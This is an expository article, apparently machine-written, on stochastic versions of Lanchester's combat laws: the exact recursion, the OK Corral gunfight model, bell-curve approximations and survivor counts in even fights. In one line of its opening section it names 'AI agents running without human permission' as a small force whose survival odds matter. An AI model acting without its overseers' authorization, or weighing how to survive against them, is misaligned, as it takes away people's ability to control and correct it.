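# Stochastic Lanchester models and the survival chances of small forces

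## What Lanchester's laws predict and what they leave out

Lanchester's laws are mathematical rules for predicting who wins a battle of attrition, in which each side loses units (such as soldiers, ships or aircraft) until one side is gone or gives up. The prediction depends on how many units each side has and how fast each unit kills enemies. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester set out the laws in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Military analysts still use them, and biologists have tried applying them to fights between ants and between chimpanzees.

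The laws come from differential equations that describe how fast each force shrinks at every moment and leave out chance. If ten units fight twelve of the same quality until one side is destroyed, the equations predict that the twelve will win every time, which is hard to believe of a fight this close. Stochastic versions treat each casualty as a random event, so they give the ten some probability of winning. How large that probability is, and how far to trust it, matters to any small group under attack, whether a patrol, an ant colony or a handful of AI agents running without human permission.

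### The square law

Lanchester began by contrasting old weapons with new ones. When men fought with swords, each man ordinarily faced one opponent, so a general who brought up twice the numbers could not get twice as many swords into action. With firearms, everyone within range can shoot at the same target, and a soldier's main defence is to kill the enemy first.

Call the starting size of the smaller force M and that of the larger force N. One unit of the smaller force kills enemies at rate a, and one unit of the larger force at rate b. If x and y are the numbers still fighting on the smaller and the larger side, the equations for modern fire are:

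dx/dt = −b·y

dy/dt = −a·x

Each side loses units at a rate that depends only on how many enemies are shooting at it. This holds only if every unit can fire at any enemy and switches at once to a new target when the old one falls. All units on a side must also be equally effective, no reinforcements may arrive, no units may withdraw, and both sides must fight to the end.

Osipov (1995), *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties*, is the English translation of articles that a Russian military journal published in 1915. It works through a battle between 1,000 riflemen and 800, in which each man hits 0.04 of an enemy per time interval. In the first interval the larger side loses 32 men and the smaller side 40. That leaves 968 against 760, which raises the ratio from 1.25 to 1.27, and in the next interval the losses are 30 and 39. The ratio keeps growing in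 this way, and the larger side still has 600 men when the smaller side has none.

As the fight goes on, ax² and by² fall at the same rate, 2abxy, so the difference between them stays constant. This gives the square law, which defines a force's strength as the killing rate of one unit times the square of the number of units. The two sides therefore start with strengths aM² and bN². MacKay (2005) points out in *Lanchester combat models* that this settles the winner in advance, because the difference can't change sign and so only the side that starts with less strength can reach zero.

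When twelve units fight ten equal units, the difference between the squares of their numbers is 144 − 100 = 44. This difference stays constant, so when the ten are gone, the larger force has √44, or about 6.6, units left. If each unit kills one enemy an hour, the fight lasts about an hour and twelve minutes. With a lead of only two units, the larger force destroys all ten enemies and loses about 5.4 of its own.

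Better units can make up for smaller numbers, but they must be much better. A force outnumbered three to one needs units nine times as good to draw level. Three times as many enemies are firing at a third as many targets, so each of its units is in nine times the danger that an enemy unit is in. Lanchester concluded that a very small force in the open can do almost nothing to a very large one. Ten units fighting a hundred of equal quality would destroy about half a unit before being wiped out.

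Several people have been credited with the square law. Lanchester printed it in the journal *Engineering* on 2 October 1914, before his book came out. Osipov's translators, Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, think he reached it without knowing of Lanchester's articles. They also credit two American naval officers with earlier versions. Bradley Fiske published a step-by-step form in 1905, and J. V. Chase wrote a staff paper in 1902 that stayed secret until 1972. The translators could find out almost nothing about Osipov himself, not even his full first name.

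### The linear law

Lanchester's other rule covers fights in which a side's extra units cannot join in attacking the same target. The simplest example is a set of simultaneous duels, with the larger side's spare units waiting in reserve. While k pairs are fighting, the smaller side loses units at rate b·k and the larger side at rate a·k, so the ratio of their losses is b to a regardless of the numbers on each side. The quantity ax − by now stays constant, and the strengths to compare are aM and bN.

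Long-range fire into an area leads to the same place by another road. Here the gunners know roughly where the enemy is but cannot pick out individuals, so they hit more often when more enemies are standing about in the area. Lanchester wrote the equations as:

dx/dt = −b·x·y

dy/dt = −a·x·y

The rates a and b now mean kills per unit for each enemy present. A larger force fires more but also presents more targets, and the two effects cancel in the ratio of losses. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) treats the two cases as separate laws, a first linear law for fighting with blades and a second for indirect fire. Both can be called the linear law when the question is who wins.

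Under the linear law, ten units still lose to twelve of equal quality, but they destroy ten of the twelve. A force outnumbered three to one needs units three times as good, compared with nine times under the square law. A small, skilled force is therefore better off fighting duels or at long range, and a large, mediocre one in an open brawl.

Lanchester used an example to show how much the outcome depends on which law applies. He imagined 100 men with machine guns, each worth sixteen riflemen in rate of fire, against 1,200 men with rifles. At long range, with both sides spread out, the riflemen lose sixteen men for every machine gunner, and they lose the battle (strength 1,600 against 1,200). If they charge to close range, where every man is an individual target, they win even if half of them fall on the way, because the remaining 600 have a strength of 360,000 against 160,000. The only change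 is who can aim at whom, and the equations don't determine that, so someone has to judge it from the battlefield.

### Whole units, falling in random order

In the earlier example of ten units against twelve, each unit kills one enemy an hour on average. After one minute, the square-law equations put the smaller force at 9.8 units, but a real force always has a whole number of units. In a real fight of this size, most likely nobody has fallen by then, and the first loss may come from the larger force.

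For large armies the fractions matter little, because thousands of separate hits and misses come out near their average. Lanchester remarked that a law based on averages "does not hold rigidly when the numbers become small", and added that a fight between equals is unstable, since any advantage tends to grow, but he did not take this further. Kearney and Martin (2019), in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, start from much the same weakness. When the sides are nearly equal, the equations leave the winner with almost no survivors, whereas in a random fight one side sooner or later gains a lead by luck and turns it into a decisive one.

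Their version replaces the smooth decline with a series of single casualties. Under the square law, the chance that the next unit to fall belongs to the smaller side is:

by / (ax + by)

With ten against twelve equals, the chance that the smaller force takes the first casualty is 12/22, or about 55 percent. In the other 45 percent of cases the count becomes ten against eleven, and the next casualty is closer to a coin toss. The chance that the first three casualties all come from the larger force is 10/22 × 10/21 × 10/20, about 11 percent. The smaller force then leads by ten to nine, and the compounding advantage of numbers works in its favour. It may still lose, but Lanchester's equations don't include this path at all. When every path is weighted by its probability, the ten win about 23 percent of the time, according to Kearney and Martin's exact figures.

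A random process of this kind is a Markov chain, meaning that its next step depends only on its present state, which here is the number of units left on each side. When ten units face nine, the odds are the same whether the larger force has just lost three units in a row or lost them in an earlier battle. This assumption makes the odds computable, but it ignores the possibility that frightened or tired units might fight worse after a bad start. A side's win probability is the chance that it still has units when the other has none.

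A birth-death process is a Markov chain that tracks a population changing by one unit at a time, up or down. Each unit adds another at rate λ and disappears at rate μ. Lanchester's battles have only the downward steps, because the upward steps represent reproduction.

### Two kinds of luck

In that example, chance acts on each unit independently, so its effects average out as numbers grow. Suppose each unit in a force has an even chance of surviving a bombardment. With ten units, the number of survivors typically differs from five by about 1.6, or 16 percent of the force. With a thousand units, it typically differs from 500 by about 16, or 1.6 percent.

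Other chance events, such as faulty ammunition, fog, panic or a foolish order, can affect a whole side at once. Someone who has to give odds before the battle also does not know a and b, and an error in either applies to every unit on that side. This shared variation does not shrink as the force grows.

Osipov had an early version of this idea. He listed leadership, morale and weapon quality as sources of what he called random errors, which are large in a single battle and likely to cancel out only over many. The smaller side won ten of the 38 nineteenth- and early twentieth-century battles on his list. Every army on the list had at least about 18,000 men, enough for luck that affects soldiers individually to mostly average out, so the upsets must have come largely from factors that affected whole armies. At Austerlitz in 1805, for instance, 75,000 French beat 83,000 Allies. Osipov's explanation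 is that Napoleon caught the Allied army in pieces and outnumbered his opponent in each of three separate fights. Whether that was skill or luck makes little difference to someone estimating the odds beforehand, because a headcount would have pointed to the wrong winner.

A stochastic model that includes only independent chance will tend to understate the uncertainty in outcomes for large forces. With ten units on a side, independent chance alone is large enough to matter, though shared variation can add to it.

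### Surviving, winning and prevailing

A force's chance of winning equals its chance of surviving in a fight to the finish, because exactly one side has anybody left. Most real fights stop earlier. A side often has a breakpoint, a level of loss at which it withdraws or surrenders. Osipov put it at roughly 20 percent, though his translators reject the idea that a fixed percentage is decisive. A force that withdraws in good order loses the battle but survives. A small force can also stay out of the enemy's sights. Lanchester said his grim conclusion about small forces did not apply to one that was hidden or dug in, because the larger side could not then bring its weapons to bear. Such a force may be far more likely to survive than any win probability suggests.

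Prevailing means beating an opponent for good, which is much harder than winning one battle. Lanchester gave the example of 1,000 men who catch an enemy force of 1,400 divided into two halves. They destroy the first 700 but have only about 700 men left to fight the second half, so the campaign ends in a draw. The time between battles also matters. Lanchester warned that an enemy fleet that had beaten one part of a divided navy might go home for repairs and return stronger for the next battle.

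A small force is unlikely to keep winning by luck over a long war. Suppose the ten units fight a fresh force of twelve three times in a row and return to full strength after each victory, an assumption that favors them. If they have a 23 percent chance of winning each battle and the battles are independent, they win all three a little over 1 percent of the time.

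## Computing the exact odds, one casualty at a time

In a fight between ten units and twelve, the casualties can fall in 646,646 different orders, and the 23 percent figure is the combined probability of all the orders in which the ten win. Listing them takes a long time, and their number grows rapidly with the size of the forces. Brown (1963), in *Theory of Combat*, found a way to calculate the same probability without listing the orders.

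### Brown's recursion

The method relies on the battle being a Markov chain. Let P(x, y) be the chance that the smaller force wins when it has x units and the larger force has y. The next casualty leaves either x against y − 1 or x − 1 against y. If q is the probability, in that position, that it falls on the larger force, then:

P(x, y) = q · P(x, y − 1) + (1 − q) · P(x − 1, y)

The chance of winning from any position is a weighted average of the chances from the two positions that can follow it. The calculation starts from two boundary conditions: P(x, 0) = 1, because a force with no enemies left has won, and P(0, y) = 0, because a force with no units left has lost.

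The kind of fighting affects only q. Under the square law, q is ax / (ax + by), which at the start is aM / (aM + bN). Under the linear law, numbers do not affect the ratio of losses, so q is a / (a + b) throughout.

For small forces of equal quality, the odds can be calculated by hand. In a one-against-one fight, each side has a 1/2 chance of winning. Under the square law, a lone unit facing two enemies has a 1/3 chance of making the first kill. It then faces one enemy, so its chance of winning is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Against three enemies, it has a 1/4 chance of making the first kill and then faces two, so its chance of winning is 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24.

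When two units fight three, the smaller side makes the first kill with probability 2/5, which leaves two against two, an even fight by symmetry. With probability 3/5 it loses a unit first, and the survivor has a 1/24 chance against three. Its chance of winning is therefore 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/24 = 9/40, or 22.5 percent.

Hankin (2024), in *Discrete Lanchester Attrition Models*, did this calculation for two fleets of identical battleships with up to nine ships on each side. The table below gives some of the results as the percentage chance that the fleet in the left-hand column wins.

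| Ships | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | vs 5 | vs 6 | vs 7 | vs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 |
| 2 | 83.3 | 50 | 22.5 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | <0.1 |
| 3 | 95.8 | 77.5 | 50 | 26.0 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 99.2 | 91.9 | 74.0 | 50 | 28.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 99.9 | 97.6 | 88.7 | 71.5 | 50 | 30.3 | 16.1 | 7.6 |

A shortfall of one ship matters less in a bigger fleet. In Hankin's table, the underdog's chance of winning rises from 16.7 percent at one against two to 30.3 percent at five against six and 33.8 percent at eight against nine. But being outnumbered by a fixed ratio matters more as fleets grow. A fleet outnumbered two to one wins 16.7 percent of the time with one ship, 8.1 percent with two, 4.2 percent with three and 2.2 percent with four. Lanchester's equations treat these four battles as the same battle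 at different scales. In the stochastic version, the underdog's chance roughly halves with each ship added to its side and two to the other, because random variation averages out in larger battles.

### Why duels help the smaller side

Under the linear law, each casualty in a fight between equal units is a fair coin toss. Two units beat three if they make three kills before they suffer two losses, which is the same as getting at least three heads in four tosses. That chance is 5/16, or 31.25 percent, compared with 22.5 percent under the square law. In general, the smaller force's chance of winning is the chance of getting at least N heads in M + N − 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability a / (a + b).

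The linear law's extra nine points come from wins in which the pair loses a unit. The pair can win in four ways. It can kill all three enemies without loss, or it can lose one unit before the first kill, between the first and the second, or between the second and the third. Winning without loss is slightly more likely under the square law (13.3 percent against 12.5), because after the first two kills the pair outnumbers the last enemy two to one. The other three orders together have a probability of 9.2 percent under the square law and 18.75 percent under the linear law.

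Duels therefore help the smaller side by letting it recover from a loss. If the pair loses a unit at the start, the survivor still has an even chance of winning the next duel. In an open fight, three enemies shoot at the survivor, so it has only a one in four chance of making the next kill. The difference widens with the size of the forces and with the gap between them. Ten units beat twelve of equal strength about 33 percent of the time in duels, ten points more than in the open. Four beat eight about 11 percent of the time, which is five times their chance under the square law.

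### One fighter against many

A force of one has no room for a loss, so it can win in only one way, by making every kill. That makes its odds easy to write down. Let r = a/b, the quality of the lone unit relative to one of its enemies. When k enemies remain, the square law gives it a chance of r / (r + k) of making the next kill. Its chance of beating n enemies is the product of these fractions:

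r/(r + 1) × r/(r + 2) × … × r/(r + n)

For a unit of equal quality, r is 1 and the product becomes 1/(n + 1)!, where the exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to n + 1. A lone unit's chance therefore falls extremely fast, from one in 120 against four enemies to about one in 40 million against ten.

Adding one or two ships to a lone ship greatly improves its odds, although they stay bad. Hankin gives the chance of two ships winning against n as (2ⁿ⁺² − n − 2)/(n + 2)!, along with a longer formula for three. Against ten ships, the chance is about one in 117,000 for two and one in 4,200 for three. The second ship multiplies the chance of victory by about 340, and the third multiplies it by another 28.

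A lone unit can make up for its lack of numbers with quality. Because r is the ratio of the two sides' killing rates, it depends on how hard a unit is to kill as well as how fast it kills. A unit that kills ten times as fast as an enemy unit and is ten times as hard to kill has an r of 100. Against ten ordinary enemies, its strength is 100 × 1² and theirs is 1 × 10², so Lanchester's equations predict a draw in which both sides dwindle to nothing together. The lone unit's actual chance of winning is the product of 100/(100 + k) for k from 1 to 10, or about 59 percent.

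The equations underestimate the lone unit because they reduce its firepower as it takes damage. Once the enemy has done half the damage needed to destroy it, they count it as half a unit with half the firepower. In the stochastic model, a unit is either alive or dead, and it shoots at the full rate until it dies. Suppose each of the ten enemies kills at a rate of one per hour. The lone unit then needs an average of a hundredth of an hour for each kill, so it is exposed to ten enemies for the first hundredth, nine for the second, and so on. That adds up to 0.55 expected hits, which gives it about a 58 percent chance of escaping all hits. Random variation in the time each kill takes raises the figure to 59 percent.

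This gap does not close as the enemy force grows, because luck cannot average out on a side that has only one unit. The equations always give a draw between n enemies and a lone unit that is n² times as good as each of them, but the lone unit's chance of winning rises from 50 percent at n = 1 towards a limit of about 61 percent.

A planner can also use the product to work out how good the lone unit has to be. For an even chance against ten enemies, it must be about 76 times as good as each of them, and for a 90 percent chance, roughly 520 times as good. Under Lanchester's square law, it would need to be 100 times as good to match the ten enemies, and would be certain to win if it were any better than that.

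If the ten must fight one at a time, the unit with an r of 100 wins each duel with probability 100/101 and wins all ten about 91 percent of the time.

### Two countdowns racing to zero

Brown solved the recursion exactly for both laws, but called the solution "cumbersome". Decades later, mathematicians independently came across the square-law problem and named it the OK Corral model, after the 1881 gunfight in Tombstone, Arizona. In *On death processes and urn models*, Kuba and Panholzer (2011) describe a version in which two groups of gunmen face each other, and at each step a gunman picked at random from all those still standing shoots one member of the other group. This is the square law for equal units. Kearney and Martin think the credit for solving the problem first belongs to Brown and to D. G. Smith, who published on it in 1965.

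The later work produced a much more intuitive way to think about the battle, replacing it with two independent countdowns. A side with k units waits a random time, loses one, and repeats this until it has none left. The average wait is proportional to the side's own current strength, a·k for the smaller force and b·k for the larger. The side whose countdown reaches zero first loses.

The race gives the correct odds because who wins depends only on the order of the casualties, and the race gets that order right, even though a side's losses in a battle depend on the enemy's strength and not on its own. The waits are exponential, so a wait is equally likely to end in the next instant however long it has already lasted. When a wait with average ax runs alongside one with average by, the second ends first with probability ax / (ax + by), which is exactly the chance that the next casualty falls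 on the larger force. When one wait ends, the other can be treated as if it had just begun, so the same reasoning covers every later casualty.

Kingman and Volkov (2003), in *Solution to the OK Corral Model via Decoupling of Friedman's Urn*, reached this separation indirectly. They ran the gunfight backwards, so that the groups grew instead of shrinking, and split the growing process into two independent ones. Kuba and Panholzer, and later Kearney and Martin, separated the two sides directly.

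The race also explains the square law. The smaller side's countdown lasts an average of a(1 + 2 + … + M), or aM(M + 1)/2, and the larger side's lasts an average of bN(N + 1)/2. For big forces these are close to half of Lanchester's strengths, aM² and bN², so his law amounts to comparing the average lengths of the two countdowns. The stochastic version adds the spread around those averages. With two equal units against three, the averages are 3 and 6 and the standard deviations are about 2.2 and 3.7, so the two distributions overlap substantially and the pair outlasts the three 22.5 percent of the time. In the battle between one very good unit and ten ordinary ones, the averages are 100 and 55. The lone unit still loses 41 percent of the time because its countdown is a single exponential wait, whose standard deviation is as large as its average.

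Because the countdowns are independent, Kearney and Martin could work out the distribution of each one separately and then calculate the chance that one outlasts the other. Write f₁, f₂ and so on for the strength of the smaller force when it has one unit, two units and so on, and g₁, g₂ and so on for the larger force. The smaller force's win probability is:

P = Σⱼ [ ∏ᵢ fⱼ / (fⱼ − fᵢ) ] × [ ∏ₖ fⱼ / (fⱼ + gₖ) ]

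Here j runs from 1 to M, i runs over the same numbers except j, and k runs from 1 to N. Under the square law, fⱼ = a·j and gₖ = b·k.

The second bracket is the lone-fighter product for a single unit of strength fⱼ against the whole larger force. The group's win probability is therefore a weighted sum of the win probabilities of imaginary lone fighters, and the first bracket gives the weights, some of which are negative. For two units of quality r, the win probability is twice that of a lone unit of quality 2r, minus that of a lone unit of quality r. For two units against three of equal quality, this gives 2 × 2/15 − 1/24 = 9/40, as before.

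The same shortcut works for unequal forces. Lanchester's equations predict a draw between ten enemies and two units that are each 25 times as good as one enemy. The formula gives the two units a 57 percent chance of winning, slightly closer to even than the 59 percent for a single unit with the same total strength. It gives results for ships of unequal quality, as Brown's solution did in 1963, although Hankin wrote that such results seemed "not at all easy to obtain".

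Kearney and Martin's version is also more general than Brown's. It accepts any rule for how strength grows with numbers, as long as each extra unit adds something. That covers cases between the two laws, such as a force whose first few units can all find targets while later ones mostly get in each other's way. It doesn't cover the pure linear law, where an extra unit adds no strength, so all the f values are the same and the first bracket divides by zero. The coin-toss count can be used in that case.

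### Recursion, formula or simulation

For most purposes, Brown's recursion is the best choice. A battle with 1,000 units on each side requires a table of a million entries, which a laptop can fill almost at once. Each entry is an average of two earlier ones with positive weights, so small rounding errors stay small. The recursion can also handle other rules for ending a battle, such as a breakpoint, if the boundary conditions are changed. The formula is better suited to forces of one, two or three units, where it is easy to see how the odds depend on quality.

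With bigger forces, the formula's alternating signs cause serious rounding errors. *Analysis of some exactly solvable diminishing urn models* (2022) gives a compact version for equal units, which for two against three is (2⁵ − 5)/120. For ten against twelve, this version adds and subtracts terms as large as 19 to get 0.231, and rounding does no harm. For fifty against fifty, the largest terms are around 4 × 10¹⁵ and the right answer is one half. Standard computer arithmetic carries about sixteen significant digits, so it stores numbers of that size only to the nearest half, which makes the rounding error as big as the answer.

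Klemm (1980), in *A Further Comparison of Deterministic and Stochastic Lanchester-Type Combat Models*, ran into the same problem on an IBM 360. He wanted the probability of every possible pair of force levels at a given time, not just the winner. Goldie (1977), in *Lanchester square-law battles*, had also solved this on paper. Klemm's exact formula for equal units took under twenty seconds per time point, while stepping through the battle numerically took almost ninety minutes for one example. But the formula contained alternating sums, and truncation errors in them produced negative variances and probabilities that added up to more than one. The probabilities from the numerical method added up to one to within about 0.0001.

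Exact fractions avoid the rounding. Kingman and Volkov calculated the chance that a gunfight with twenty on each side leaves exactly five survivors. The answer is a fraction with a 41-digit numerator and a 42-digit denominator, or about 5.4 percent. That number was right, but the general formula printed above it was wrong, and they did not publish a correction until 2019. The error shows up even in a two-against-two fight, where the original formula gives a probability of two-thirds for one survivor and two-thirds for two, when the first should be one-third. Anyone who programs one of these formulas would do well to check it first against the recursion on a small battle.

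Simulation means playing out the battle many times with random numbers and counting the wins. It becomes necessary when the number of units on each side no longer fully describes the state of the fight, for instance when the units differ in type, run out of ammunition or fight worse after a bad start. With 10,000 runs, an estimate of a 23 percent chance has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, which is good enough for almost any use. Simulation works poorly for the low probabilities that matter most to a very small force. A lone unit facing ten equals would win about once in 40 million battles, so 10,000 runs would almost certainly show no wins. Multiplying ten fractions by hand gives the exact figure in a minute.

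## Estimating the odds when forces are large

Brown's recursion can give the odds of a battle between thousands of units, but each answer is a single number that doesn't show how the odds would change if both armies were ten times as large. *Theory of Combat* also gives approximations that do show this, one for each of Lanchester's laws. Kearney and Martin derive the square-law approximation from the race between two countdowns.

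### From the race to a bell curve

The smaller force's countdown lasts about aM²/2 on average. Its spread comes from the variances (the squared standard deviations) of its separate waits, which add up because the waits are independent. The wait with k units left has a standard deviation of a·k, the same as its average, so the total is:

variance = a²(1² + 2² + … + M²) ≈ a²M³/3

The larger force's countdown has an average of about bN²/2 and a variance of about b²N³/3. A sum of many independent waits, none of which dominates the others, closely follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and so does the gap between two such sums. The gap between the countdowns averages ½(aM² − bN²). Its variance is the sum of the two variances, since luck on either side can move it. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives:

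θ = ½(aM² − bN²) / √((a²M³ + b²N³)/3)

The smaller force wins if the gap is positive, which happens with probability Φ(θ), where Φ is the standard table for the bell curve. Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(−1) about 16 percent, Φ(−2) about 2 percent and Φ(−3) about 0.1 percent. The top of the fraction is half the difference between Lanchester's two strengths, and the bottom is the amount by which luck typically shifts it.

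For ten units against twelve of equal quality, the numerator is −22 and the denominator is about 30.2, so θ is −0.73. The formula therefore gives the ten a 23.3 percent chance of winning, compared with an exact figure of 23.1 percent. Even for two units against three, it gives 23.2 percent against an exact 22.5, which is surprisingly close for a sum of only two or three waits.

The formula fails badly for a lone unit, because the unit's countdown is a single exponential wait, which is far from a bell curve. Against ten equals, the formula gives a lone unit about one chance in 300 of winning, but the true chance is one in 40 million. If the lone unit is ten times as good as each enemy, the formula instead underestimates its chance, giving 0.9 percent when the true figure is 1.5 percent.

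Duels fit the same race, except that every wait on a side has the same average, a for the smaller force and b for the larger. The countdowns then average aM and bN, with variances a²M and b²N, so the linear law has its own version:

θ = (aM − bN) / √(a²M + b²N)

For ten against twelve equals, this gives 33.5 percent, and the exact coin-toss count gives 33.2.

### The same ratio in bigger battles

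Multiplying both forces by 100 multiplies the top of the square-law fraction by 10,000 but the bottom by only 1,000, so θ becomes ten times as large. Under both the square and linear laws, θ grows with the square root of the scale. The table shows the smaller side's chance when it has five units for every six of equal quality on the other side.

| Forces | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 vs 12 | 23% | 33% |
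| 30 vs 36 | 10% | 23% |
| 100 vs 120 | 1% | 9% |
| 300 vs 360 | 0.003% | 1% |
| 1,000 vs 1,200 | about 1 in 7 trillion | about 1 in 100,000 |

Lanchester's equations give the smaller side no chance at any scale. That is badly wrong for the top row but, considering only independent chance, right for the bottom one. Turner (2007) states the general result behind this pattern in *Convergence of Markov processes near saddle fixed points*. Over any fixed period, the probability that such a process deviates from its equations by more than a given fraction falls exponentially as the numbers grow.

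The estimate of one in 7 trillion is about twice the model's true figure, because the bell curve is inaccurate so far from its centre. A bell curve extends without limit in both directions, but a countdown can't last less than zero time. For a heavily outnumbered force of equal quality to win, the enemy's countdown usually has to be unusually short, and the bell curve overstates the chance of that. The error can be much worse when the ratio is more lopsided. For ten against twenty, the formula gives 0.31 percent and the recursion gives 0.07 percent.

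The recursion is therefore the better method for calculating small probabilities. The choice of method hardly matters when the result is in the trillionths, because both methods leave out shared variation, which could let the force of a thousand win far more often than that.

### How large a deficit luck can make up

For equal units and forces of similar size, the square-law formula simplifies to:

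θ ≈ −√3 · (N − M) / √(N + M)

This version compares the deficit N − M with the square root of the number of units on the field. Kingman (1999), in *Martingales in the OK Corral*, proved that it gives the right probability in the limit of large forces, provided the deficit grows in proportion to that square root.

A force of 90 units beats a force of 100 a little over 10 percent of the time. A force of 9,000 facing 10,000 is also 10 percent smaller, but θ is about −12.6, so it has no realistic chance of winning. To have a 10 percent chance against 10,000, the smaller side can be short by only about 104 units. The table gives the deficit at which the smaller side has roughly a 10 percent chance.

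| Larger force | Deficit, square law | Deficit, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 104 | 180 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,046 | 1,812 |

With luck, a force a hundred times as large can overcome a deficit only about ten times as large. As a share of the force, the deficit that luck can overcome falls from 30 percent at ten units to 0.1 percent at a million. In duels, that deficit is about 1.7 times as large (the factor is √3 for large forces), but it still grows only with the square root of the force's size.

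Kingman's rule of thumb is that a side can be confident of winning an open fight if it leads by more than twice the square root of the two sides' combined numbers. With 5,100 against 4,900, the total is 10,000, its square root is 100, and the lead of 200 is exactly twice that. The smaller side then wins fewer than three times in 10,000, although it is only 4 percent smaller.

For the French at Austerlitz, θ would have been about −35 if they had been equal in quality to the Allies and had fought them all at once in the open. That is far too low for independent chance to explain the French victory.

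### Whose luck counts when quality differs

A small force can make up for its numbers with better units, but the two sides then contribute unequally to the uncertainty. When the two strengths are equal (aM² = bN²), the smaller force's share of the variance is N/M times its opponent's. Suppose a hundred units face a thousand, and each of the hundred is 100 times as good as an enemy unit. The sides are equal in strength, but ten elevenths of the variance comes from the smaller force's losses. Each of those losses removes a large piece of fighting power, so their timing matters a great deal.

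A hundred units outnumbered ten to one win about 90 percent of the time if they are 118 times as good as their enemies, and roughly 10 percent of the time if they are 86 times as good. A lone unit facing ten enemies needs to be about 520 times as good to win 90 percent of the time. Quality predicts the outcome far better when the smaller force has a hundred units than when it has one.

How much chance can affect a level fight depends mostly on the size of the smaller force. Suppose ten excellent units face a million poor ones at level strength. The million barely contribute to the variance, but the luck of the ten can still shift the balance by the equivalent of more than a third of their strength. A small force will struggle to reach level strength, though, because under the square law each of the ten would have to be ten billion times as effective as an enemy unit.

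### Evenly matched sides and the OK Corral

When two equal forces fight, θ is zero and each side wins half the time. Lanchester's equations predict that they destroy each other completely. Williams and McIlroy (1998), in *The OK Corral and the Power of the Law*, asked how many gunmen are actually left standing in the OK Corral model, the stochastic square law for equal units. They worked out the average number of survivors by recursion for a total of 16,384 gunmen, split in various ways:

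| Starting numbers | Average survivors | Lanchester's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 vs 8,192 | 904 | 0 |
| 8,200 vs 8,184 | 915 | 512 |
| 8,224 vs 8,160 | 1,059 | 1,024 |
| 8,320 vs 8,064 | 2,024 | 2,048 |
| 8,704 vs 7,680 | 4,093 | 4,096 |

The equations predict the number of survivors well unless the sides are very close in size. With a lead of 64 gunmen, the predicted number is off by about 3 percent. The equations are still poor at predicting which side the survivors will belong to, since the side with 64 fewer gunmen wins about 19 percent of the time.

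Williams and McIlroy found that with N gunmen on each side, the average number of survivors is very close to:

1.05 × N^(3/4)

For 8,192 a side, this gives 904.7 survivors, compared with the computed 904.4. The number of survivors grows more slowly than the size of the forces. With 10,000 a side, about 1,050 survive, or 10 percent of one side's starting strength. With a million a side, about 33,000 survive, or 3 percent. The two mathematicians first noticed the unusual exponent in simulations and then looked for a reason.

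In a race between two equal countdowns, the gap between their finishing times is typically of order N^(3/2), because each finishing time has a variance of order N³. When the loser's countdown ends, the winner's therefore still has a time of that order to run. A side with S units left has an average of S²/2 to run, so S² is of order N^(3/2), and the number of survivors, S, is of order N^(3/4).

Williams and McIlroy started from the difference between the squares of the two forces' sizes, which Lanchester's equations hold constant. In an even gunfight, each death raises or lowers this difference by roughly the number of people still standing, with almost equal chances. These changes partly cancel, and their total is again of order N^(3/2). At the end one side has no one left, so the difference is the square of the number of survivors.

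The pushes are larger when more people are standing, so about seven eighths of the variance arises while the first half of the gunmen fall. With 8,192 a side at the start, the typical lead is still only about 140 at halfway, when each side has around 4,100 left. The square law then turns a lead of that size into more than 1,000 survivors. In a series of duels, where a lead brings no further advantage, the winning side would end with about 100 survivors on average.

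Those averages hide a wide spread. Kingman worked out the distribution of survivors for large battles, and *A random walk among random graphs* (2024) gives it in a compact form, with Z a standard normal variable:

S ≈ (8/3)^(1/4) × N^(3/4) × √|Z|

For 8,192 a side, this puts the number of survivors between about 390 and 1,410 in eight fights out of ten.

Brooks (1965), in *The Stochastic Properties of Large Battle Models*, proposed a test for when a battle model needs only a few runs to give good estimates. He called a model stochastically determined if the standard deviation of results such as each side's casualties is small compared with the starting number of weapons. In the fight between 8,192 and 8,192, each side's casualties have a standard deviation of about 530, or 6 percent of its force, and the percentage falls as the battle grows. A few runs would therefore give a fair estimate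 of the casualties, but they would be almost no help in predicting the winner, since equal sides have even chances of winning at any size.

### Proofs, and the gunfight run backwards

Williams and McIlroy called their argument heuristic, and Kingman supplied the proof a year later using martingales, which are quantities whose expected future value equals their present value. The simplest one here is (x + ½)² − (y + ½)², where x and y are the numbers still standing on each side. It is the random counterpart of Lanchester's difference of squares, which stays constant throughout a battle rather than only on average.

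Another of Kingman's martingales yields the 3/4 power almost at once. If T is the total number of gunmen in an even fight and S is the number of survivors, then:

average of S(S + 1)(S + 2)(3S + 1) = T(T + 1)(T + 2)

For large forces, the left side is about three times the average of S⁴ and the right side is about T³, so S must be of order T^(3/4). The identity is exact even for small fights. With two gunmen on each side, one survives with probability 1/3 and two survive with probability 2/3. The left side is then 24/3 + 2 × 168/3 = 120, which equals the right side, 4 × 5 × 6.

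*An Application of Martingale Methods to Conflict Models* (1976) had already used a martingale to approximate both the probability of winning and the distribution of survivors. Kuba and Panholzer also point to a 1998 work by W. Stadje that contained several of the limiting results and that later authors apparently didn't know about. In *Stochastic aspects of Lanchester's theory of warfare* (2002), Kingman extended the Williams and McIlroy result to a more general version of Lanchester's model and found that running the battle backwards was a more powerful technique than martingales.

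Kingman and Volkov showed that the gunfight, run backwards, is the same process as an urn studied by Bernard Friedman. The urn holds black and white balls, and at each step someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds a ball of the opposite colour. If black balls are in the majority, the next ball added is more likely to be white, so the urn tends towards balance, whereas in the gunfight a majority tends to grow. The chance that an even fight between N and N ends with S survivors on a given side is S/(2N) times the chance that an urn starting with S balls, all of one colour, at some point holds exactly N of each.

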